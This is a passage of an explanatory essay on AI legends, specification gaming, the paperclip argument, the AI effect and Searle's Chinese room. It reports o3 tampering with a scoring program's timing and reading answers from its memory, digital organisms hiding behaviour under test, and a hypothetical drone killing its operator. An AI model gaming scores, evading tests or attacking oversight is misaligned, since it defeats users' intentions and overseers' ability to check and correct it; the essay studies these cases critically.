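Many people who doubt these stories tell them anyway. The programmer Neil Fraser published a version of the tank story in 1998 and wrote that it might be apocryphal, but that this "doesn't really matter" because it illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks so well. Snopes' *Quality is the First Occupation*, an article about the translation legend, says that such tales "probably aren't true, but they could be", and that this is enough for most people.

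Fraser's view has some merit. The tank story shows in under a minute why a good test score can mislead, and people remember it. A teacher can also make a sound point with an invented example, as Ned Block did with his machine that looks up its replies. Nobody objects that the machine never existed, because Block said he had made it up.

Gwern argues that people should stop telling the story. It gives listeners no idea how common or serious dataset bias is, and it doesn't help researchers who need real cases to test their tools on. It may also make people complacent, since it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot. Gwern is more worried about systems that do well at a wrongly stated objective, a problem that better data can't fix.

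Hutchins had a similar complaint about the proverb. He pointed out that genuine mistakes were easy to find, such as one system's translation of the French for "children and pregnant women" as "pregnant children and women". In 2003 he added that by then anyone could get mistakes like this from online translators, but that the old stories about earlier systems were still false.

An invented example does little harm while its teller admits that it is invented. But the admission tends to disappear, as it did between Dreyfus's article and his book and in retellings of the husky experiment. Listeners then take the story as evidence of what machines have done. The story misleads them because the network in the legend fails completely, whereas the X-ray networks kept some real skill, which made their flaws harder to detect. A real case illustrates the legend's point almost as briefly: a program scored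 94.0 per cent on discussion posts and 57.3 per cent on web pages.

Dietterich's experience also casts doubt on how well the legend works as a warning. He called the bubbles "the oldest mistake in the book", so he apparently already knew the tank story, but his team still made the mistake. He concluded that researchers should always randomise the order of the photographs, even if they have no idea what might otherwise go wrong.

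## Stories of machines that pursue the wrong goal

The network in the tank legend fails as soon as it is given new photographs. In other stories, the machine succeeds at something its makers didn't want. Gwern considers this the more serious problem, and people told stories about it long before computers existed. Some of the modern stories describe real experiments. Others are fables or thought experiments, and in 2023 news outlets reported one thought experiment as a real event.

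### Wiener, Samuel and the literal-minded broom

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) used old tales to warn about computers. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and almost drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works brings him that sum as consolation, because the machinery has killed his son. The magic in these tales gives people what they ask for, even when they obviously want something else.

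Wiener thought machines could do the same. If a program maximises the output of bottles, the factory's owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned warfare from games might win on points in a way that destroyed its own country.

Wiener gave two reasons to expect such trouble. The first was that learning machines can outdo their designers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program at IBM had beaten the man who wrote it. The second was that machines act so fast that people may understand a mistake too late. If people can't intervene once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they must make sure beforehand that it has "the purpose which we really desire". *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks from AI, describes this as an early warning that a machine's purpose may not match human preferences.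 That description is fair but omits Wiener's condition that people can't stop the machine in time.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He denied that a machine has a will and said that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

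This doesn't answer Wiener's main point. The bottle factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions. Wiener never wrote that machines have a will, although he invited that reading by comparing them to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed people and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

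The two men did disagree about whether a machine can produce anything new. Samuel had given his program the rules of checkers and a method of learning, but the program itself worked out how much weight to give each feature of a position. The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is therefore true only if "put in" includes consequences that nobody foresaw, and in that sense it offers little reassurance.

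Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also quoted Wiener's view from 1952 that the danger came from human stupidity embodied in machines and not from any independent will, which is close to what Samuel had argued in 1960.

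Journalists tended to blur the difference between a machine that rebels and one that does harm by obeying. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would rule over people. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) listed the sorcerer's apprentice alongside Frankenstein's monster, although the monster turns against its maker and the apprentice's enchanted broom does as it is told. Someone watching for rebellion may miss a machine that is faithfully following bad instructions.

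### The paperclip machine

The best-known modern version of the story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argues that a superintelligent machine need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

The second passage explains how this might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

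Many retellings add someone who orders the paperclips. In TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), people give the system the single goal of maximising paperclips. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), a paperclip company wants to automate its production. These versions make the danger look easy to avoid, because the obvious response is that nobody should give a powerful machine such a silly order.

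Bostrom uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, different from the one the programmers had meant to give the machine. In his text, no company orders the machine to make them. Still, Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading, because the same paragraph ends with a warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, which sounds like the story of the monkey's paw.

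Yudkowsky used the example on a mailing list at about the same time. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, he has since specified that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. The "squiggle" in the new name is a tiny molecular shape that nobody would want. The husky program made a similar mistake when it learned to look for snow, although its makers had labelled the pictures by animal.

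Researchers now call it outer misalignment when people state the wrong goal, and inner misalignment when the machine learns a goal different from the stated one. Those terms came into use around 2019, so Yudkowsky was describing an old example in newer language. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in designing the goal system could refer to either.

### The argument behind the story

The thought experiment illustrates an argument with three premises:

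1. Capability doesn't fix goals. A machine could be extremely good at getting results and have almost any aim.
2. Most goals reward gaining resources. Whatever the aim, more energy, materials and computers usually help.
3. A slightly wrong goal can be disastrous if a sufficiently powerful machine pursues it.

If all three are true, a very capable machine could do enormous harm without malice and without anyone intending it.

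Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an arbitrary goal is likely, or that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy.

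The most common objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know better than to fill it with paperclips. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Keith Henson suggested that if the machine thought about what paperclips are for, it might switch to plastic or report covers, then reconsider fastening papers together at all and make magnetic media instead. But Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding paper together, when making them is this machine's final goal. Yudkowsky's (2004) answer repeats the point Henson was disputing, that as the machine learns, "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

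Such a machine might fully understand that people don't want to die for the sake of paperclips, but that knowledge would not give it a reason to stop. A fraudster can likewise understand what a victim wants and use that knowledge to rob her. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a broader definition of intelligence that includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. By that definition, the paperclip machine isn't very intelligent, but a machine that could outplan everyone would be just as dangerous whatever people called it.

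*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a better objection, arguing that intelligence and values develop together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always has values built in. Language models may be similar, since they learn from human writing and could absorb human values along with human knowledge. If so, a goal as alien as making paperclips is much less likely than the thesis alone suggests. Their values wouldn't necessarily be good, though, since human writing also contains plenty of greed and cruelty.

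The second premise is part of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine that cures cancer and one that calculates digits of pi have unrelated goals, but both would get further with more computers, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. Each also has a reason to stop people changing its goal, because a machine with a new goal would no longer work towards the old one. Yudkowsky adds in *Paperclip maximizer* that the machine would seek matter and energy, do whatever science it needed and try to colonise galaxies. Bostrom again notes exceptions. For example, a machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

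Even if power would be useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine will seize it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that machines will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming much more about what they are like and what they want. More money would help almost anyone's plans, but most people don't rob banks, because robbery is risky and conflicts with other things they care about.

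In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to find some truth in the claim, but doubts that it predicts much, because it isn't always possible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a fortune or a large group of loyal friends would give someone more power depends on what that person wants to do. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. It is therefore much stronger for the machine in the thought experiment than for ordinary software.

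The third premise depends on what a goal leaves out. If people care about ten things and a machine's goal includes only nine, the machine will sacrifice all of the tenth whenever that gains it a little more of the nine. Multicore and colleagues give the example of a machine whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which could succeed by vaporising everyone. They also cite Yudkowsky's example of a machine that treats smiles as a stand-in for happiness and covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces to increase their number.

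All these examples assume that the machine pushes its goal to the extreme and that nobody can stop it. Without those assumptions, small errors needn't be disastrous. People's values differ somewhat, yet they usually manage to live together, partly because nobody has unlimited power. A machine might also have a modest goal, or let people correct it. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request, which would reduce the risk from careless wording. But this works only if its designers have already made it care about what people intend.

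The argument therefore identifies a way things could go badly wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. The likelihood depends largely on how training shapes a machine's goals and on whether people can still intervene, which was Wiener's concern in 1960.

### What machines have actually done

Researchers have seen many smaller cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described one in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They had trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route.

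The program learned to ignore the race and circle in a lagoon, where it knocked over three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players. Clark and Amodei had used the score as a proxy for racing well, but the program could score highly without doing so. It had learned by trial and error which moves brought points, and nothing in the result suggests that it wanted power or would have resisted being switched off.

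*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many more cases, reported by the researchers who ran the experiments. In most of them, a computer generated variations of a program or a simulated creature, kept those that scored best and repeated the process. Karl Sims, for example, wanted creatures that could move quickly, but some grew tall and fell over instead. Another system was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The test checked only whether the items in the output were in order, so the repaired program returned an empty list.

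Charles Ofria wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate eventually began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment while continuing to do so outside it. Selection had favoured mutants that passed the test, without the organisms knowing they were being tested.

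These accounts are far better evidence than the tank legend because each has a named witness. But the collection can't show how common such failures are, since researchers contributed the cases that had surprised them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how often o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, tried to exploit faults in the scoring of its tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, June 2025).

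| Set of tasks | Runs in which o3 tried to game the score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 39 of 128 | About 30 per cent |
| HCAST (a broader set, mostly software tasks) | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7 per cent |

METR thought the gap arose because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and interfered with how the program measured time.

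METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model could identify the user's intention when asked, but it had still gamed the score. This is useful evidence against the idea that a clever machine would do what people want because it understands what they want. The rates apply to one model from spring 2025 on two sets of tests, so they can't stand for all models or for everyday use.

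### Two events that didn't happen as reported

In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, an experiment in which two chatbots negotiated over how to divide some books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each bot. The bots first learned from negotiations between people and then practised on each other. Their reward depended on the deal they got, not on whether they used proper English, so when both kept learning, their messages drifted into strings such as "to me to me to me".

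The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the two bots fixed during practice, which kept the language closer to English. Weeks later, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

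The true story is a mild case of a reward that left out something the designers cared about. Most of the coverage overlooked the more interesting result that some bots learned to negotiate as if they valued a worthless item, so they could later "concede" it for something better.

There is even less evidence for the drone story. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In this account, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

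The story spread around the world at the start of June. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run and wouldn't need to run to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but the story's plausibility then rests on the same kind of argument as the paperclip story, so it isn't evidence for that argument.

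| Story | Source | What happened | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broom and the bottle factory | Wiener, 1960 | Nothing; a fable and an imagined case | Obeying an instruction can defeat its purpose |
| The paperclip machine | Bostrom, 2003 | Nothing; a thought experiment | Great capability and a worthless goal could go together |
| The boat race | Clark and Amodei, 2016 | A program beat human scores by 20 per cent without finishing the race | A score can be a poor proxy for what designers want |
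| Digital evolution | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Many programs passed tests in unwanted ways | Such failures are real and varied, but their frequency is unknown |
| o3 and its tests | METR, 2025 | The model tried to game about 30 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another | A language model may game a score even though it can identify the user's intention |
| Facebook's negotiating bots | Lewis and colleagues, 2017 | Their English deteriorated, and the researchers changed the training | A reward that ignores language won't preserve it |
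| The "rogue drone" | Hamilton, 2023 | Nothing; a thought experiment that the press reported as a simulation | Nothing about how any real drone behaves |

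## Why solved tasks stop counting as intelligence

The boat-racing program scored well without racing well because its designers had chosen a poor proxy. People who judge machines can make the same mistake when they treat one task as a sign of intelligence. Once a machine can do it, many of them decide that the task never required intelligence. AI researchers call this the AI effect, usually as a complaint.

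The best-known description of this pattern comes from Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2016) quotes her as saying that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics said "That's not thinking". Tesler made a similar point when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter helped spread a misquoted version, which refers to AI instead of intelligence, by printing it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

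The misquotation describes a different habit. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) complained that once a system such as handwriting recognition became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. The article quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". This habit is partly about what to call a technology, and it has since reversed, with companies now advertising quite ordinary software as AI. McCorduck and Tesler were describing a change in what people think intelligence is. Their remarks are impressions rather than counts of cases, but chess fits them well.

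### Chess as a proxy

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". No machine could examine every line of play, so they expected a good one to need something like a person's sense of which moves are worth considering.

Hofstadter went further in 1979, in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that a program with this ability wouldn't be limited to chess. He presented this as personal speculation.

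Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had no such ability. A program of its kind lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, for example by counting the pieces left. Then it works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two figures for Deep Blue's speed. Seirawan, a grandmaster, put it at 200 million positions a second. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata put it at about 18 billion in three minutes, or about 100 million a second.

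Simon and Munakata doubted that speed explained the victory. The program was twice as fast as the version Kasparov had beaten in 1996. But even after discarding lines that didn't matter, it had four or five moves to consider at each step, so looking one step further multiplied the work by four or five. Doubling the speed therefore let it look only about half a step further (log 2 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 0.46). They attributed the win mostly to chess knowledge, such as the ability to value a bishop more highly with some arrangements of pawns than with others. They inferred this from the quality of the play, since IBM said little about the program's chess knowledge.

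John McCarthy was less impressed. Chess had been called the fruit fly of AI, a simple subject for studying general principles. His *AI as Sport* (1997) complained that programmers had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing. To win tournaments, they had dropped methods that people use, such as rejecting a move because a similar one had already turned out badly. Their programs also analysed the board only as a whole, while people often treat its two sides as partly separate. McCarthy thought people would play chess on an 8-by-32 board almost as well as ordinary chess, but existing programs couldn't search it deeply.

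### What they said about Deep Blue

Newell and Shaw died before the matches. Simon gave his opinion in February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. In a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking", though he hadn't expected brute force to play so large a part. The following year, he and Munakata described three levels of difficulty and put grandmaster chess near the top of the middle level. Simon still credited the machine with thinking, but he now ranked the task well below the core of human intellect.

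Hofstadter reacted in the opposite way. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the same reporter. He now put music and literature above chess, although his book had ranked the three together. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) makes clear that he had always been interested in how people think. He could therefore learn little from a machine that won by other means.

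McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the program wasn't intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Davis added that it couldn't answer a beginner's question, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane. Hofstadter said that it bypassed deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that claiming it doesn't think about chess is like claiming an aeroplane doesn't fly. They disagreed about whether thinking is like flying, which can be done in several ways, or like flapping, which is only one way to fly.

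### The goalposts argument

People who complain about the AI effect often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. The accusation runs like this:

1. Before any machine could do a certain task, critics said that the task required intelligence.
2. A machine now does it.
3. The critics now say that it didn't require intelligence, and name a harder task.
4. The task is the same as before, so they changed their minds only because a machine succeeded.
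5. They would do the same with any task, so their verdicts tell us nothing about machines.

The fourth step is the weak one, because critics had also learned *how* a machine could do the task. People become good at chess by using other abilities, such as learning and planning, so great skill at chess is a sign that a person has them. IBM's method for Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without those abilities, and that chess was therefore a poor proxy for them.

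McDermott's essay shows where this reply can go wrong. Many commentators dismissed Deep Blue because it searched "blindly", but he argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent. A single neuron isn't intelligent either. If grandmasters succeed by unconsciously comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, that method would look just as blind in a computer. The objection to Deep Blue has to be that it lacked other abilities, not that people understood how it worked.

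### Fair and evasive revisions

A new standard is clearly fair if the critic stated it, or the reason for it, before the machine succeeded. People often find out that a test is a poor proxy for intelligence only when a machine exploits it, so critics who change their standard afterwards can still be fair if they admit that the old one was wrong, name an ability that the machine lacks, and say what result would satisfy them. The new standard should also be one that ordinary people can meet.

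| Person | Earlier position | Response to Deep Blue | By this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Searle | From 1980: running a program isn't enough to produce a mind | It isn't conscious, so it lacks human intelligence | No revision, though no performance could satisfy him |
| Hofstadter | 1979: an unbeatable chess program would need general intelligence | Chess doesn't need thought, but music and literature do | Late but mostly fair, since he admitted his error and named new tasks |
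| Simon | 1958: a chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect | It thinks, but chess is only moderately difficult | Fair to the machine, though he lowered the rank of chess without saying so |

Hofstadter's new standard was still vague, because he didn't say how good a machine's music would have to be. Even a fair standard can be a poor test of general intelligence. In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. Twenty years later AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, but it was as narrow as Deep Blue.

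### Moravec's paradox

Choosing a better proxy requires some theory of which tasks need general ability. One candidate is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a small child's skills of perception and movement (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*). The usual explanation is that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), quoted in the same article, Newell had already described much the same idea as a "myth" that had grown up in the field.

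The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. He argues that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find worth working on. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or tasks that defeat both, such as predicting next year's earthquakes. If researchers leave those out, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other, whether or not the paradox holds in general.

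A fair test would use tasks that nobody had picked with AI in mind. *Artificial Effort* (2026) comes close, because it gave language models tasks that behavioural economists use to make people work hard. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition, which economists regard as demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which is dull but easy. Both results fit the paradox. The Sudoku result doesn't, because Sudoku is hard for both people and the models. These are too few tasks to show whether the paradox holds in general.

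Robotics provides better evidence. On *Robobench* (2025), a set of tests for models that might control robots, one model scored 82 out of 100 at working out what an object's features are for. The best score at understanding a scene from the robot's own viewpoint was 54. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec expected computers to automate most information handling while people continued to do the building, cleaning and transport. That prediction has held up fairly well, except that some taxis now drive themselves.

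The paradox fits language less well. Language models were passing for people in small talk before they proved major theorems. The paradox predicts the opposite order, because any five-year-old can hold a conversation and almost nobody can do research in mathematics. Some of the models' odd failures also have a simpler explanation than evolution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported that models that excelled at mathematics contests could still miscount the letters in a word. Such models process text in chunks of several letters, which obscures spelling.

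Some writers stretch the idea to cover these cases. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models playing the text adventure *Zork*, includes "understanding context" among the things that are hard for machines according to the paradox. Almost any mistake could count as a failure to understand context, so this version is very hard to refute and less useful than the narrower claim about seeing and moving.

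### AI-complete tasks

A second theory holds that some tasks are "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could do them. The term dates from the 1980s and borrows from the idea of NP-complete problems. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others, because each can be translated into the rest. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a similar definition for AI-complete tasks, but calling a task AI-complete still expresses a belief, because nobody has shown how to translate, say, driving a car into summarising a novel.

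Translation was a favourite candidate for a task that would require general intelligence. Take the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." In French, a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so the translator has to know which of them "it" refers to, which takes some knowledge of how objects fit inside others. Since any fact about the world might matter in some sentence, perfect translation seemed to require knowing nearly everything.

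Online translation services weakened this argument in the 2010s, when they became very useful but could do nothing else. Language models then gave it some support, because systems trained to predict text turned out to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about physics. Skill with language brought a good deal of breadth but not everything, as the robot tests show, so the strict claim that solving one such task would solve them all looks wrong. A defender can reply that no machine translates perfectly, but no human translator does either.

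### Original mathematics

One of Simon's 1957 predictions was that a machine would prove an important new theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. That month its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People who had said that language models could only recombine their training text, and so would never prove anything important and new, were wrong and should admit it, as Hofstadter did about chess.

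The best objection to Deep Blue, that it could only play chess, is much weaker against Google DeepMind's agents, which used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory (Radar Digital, December 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*). Gemini 4 is a general-purpose model, and models of this kind also write software and hold conversations. Dismissing their proofs as "just computation" repeats the mistake that McDermott criticised in 1997.

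Another objection is fair because it predates the results. Searle said in 1996 that chess was "not like football or war", since both players can see everything and every position has a best move. Mathematics is far richer than chess, but it also has exact rules, and a computer can check a finished proof. A system can therefore practise on problems and reliably find out whether it succeeded. Success there is weaker evidence of skill at diplomacy or raising children, where nobody can check the answer like this.

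Some critics may now say that the real test is to pose deep questions or build new theories. They have some grounds in the Cohen–Lenstra work, where the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents. But many human mathematicians spend their careers on questions that other people posed, and nobody doubts their intelligence. If critics adopt this standard, they should say what sort of question or theory would satisfy them, before a machine produces one.

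## How strong AI, human-level AI and AGI came to be confused

After Deep Blue's victory, people argued about whether a machine that plays chess well must be thinking. The American philosopher John Searle had already separated ability from thought in 1980, when he used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Later writers used the same name for machines with great abilities. "Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" came into use for overlapping ideas, and many people now treat all three terms as synonyms.

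### What Searle meant by strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) contrasted two views of what computers can contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool that helps psychologists state and test their theories precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and the program explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he rejected both claims of strong AI.

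His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People assume he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said the program therefore understood the story.

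Searle answered with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room, unable to read any Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, and he doesn't know that they call these a script, a story and questions. He also has rules in English that tell him which characters to send back in response to which others, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

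The argument runs like this:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, as Searle does in the room.
2. Searle could follow any such program, even one that gave perfect answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough by itself to produce understanding.
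5. Strong AI holds that it is enough, so strong AI is false.

SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a shorter version of the argument. Programs consist of syntax, or rules about the form of symbols. Minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about something. Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so programs aren't enough for minds. The notes treat the claim about syntax as a logical truth, because the same symbols can have any number of interpretations. But that shows only that symbols on a page don't determine what they mean, not that they couldn't acquire a meaning inside a working system.

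### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley objected that Searle is only one part of the room, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so he concluded that the system wouldn't understand it either.

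In this reply, Searle assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorised program forms a second system in his head, which understands Chinese while he does not. Searle thought this absurd. He wrote that the part of the man that speaks English knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows more than that, so Searle comes close to assuming what he needs to prove, as he accused his opponents of doing.

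The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample from the philosopher David Cole. If each neuron in an English speaker's brain were conscious, the neurons might find it implausible that together they understood English, and they would be wrong. A part of a system may therefore be a poor judge of what the whole understands.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot and follow the same kind of rules without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera. He also pointed out that the researchers had tacitly conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. That is a good point against strong AI as he defined it, but it leaves open whether a suitably connected computer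 could understand.

Searle's paper appeared with comments from 27 researchers, and philosophers still disagree about his argument. The argument strongly supports the view that good answers don't guarantee understanding. It is less convincing as a proof that no programmed computer could understand anything, because that depends on assuming that if the man in the room doesn't understand, the whole system doesn't either.

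### A claim about understanding, not ability

Searle's argument sets no limit on what machines can do, because he assumes from the start that the program's answers are perfect. He wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are about things. A language model that proves a theorem doesn't refute him, and his argument gives no reason to expect that the model will fail to prove another.

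Searle accepted that machines can think. He considered people to be machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think as well. He denied only that running the right program could by itself make a machine think. He compared the opposite view to expecting a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched.

Searle later changed how he described the conclusion of his 1980 argument. In 2010 he wrote that he had shown running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the argument was about understanding, so it doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

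Other writers dropped the requirement of a mind from the definition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI". In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) writes about "powerful, versatile machines" that reach AGI, and worries about whether people could keep them stable and obedient. Those worries would be the same whether or not the machines understood anything in Searle's sense.

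Searle's "strong AI" was a strong claim about computers, and his "weak AI" was a more modest one. Neither term described how powerful a machine was, so a program could outperform every human expert and still be only weak AI in his sense. A reader who sees "strong AI" without his definition will naturally assume it means a powerful machine, which explains the change in meaning.

### Two inventions of "AGI"

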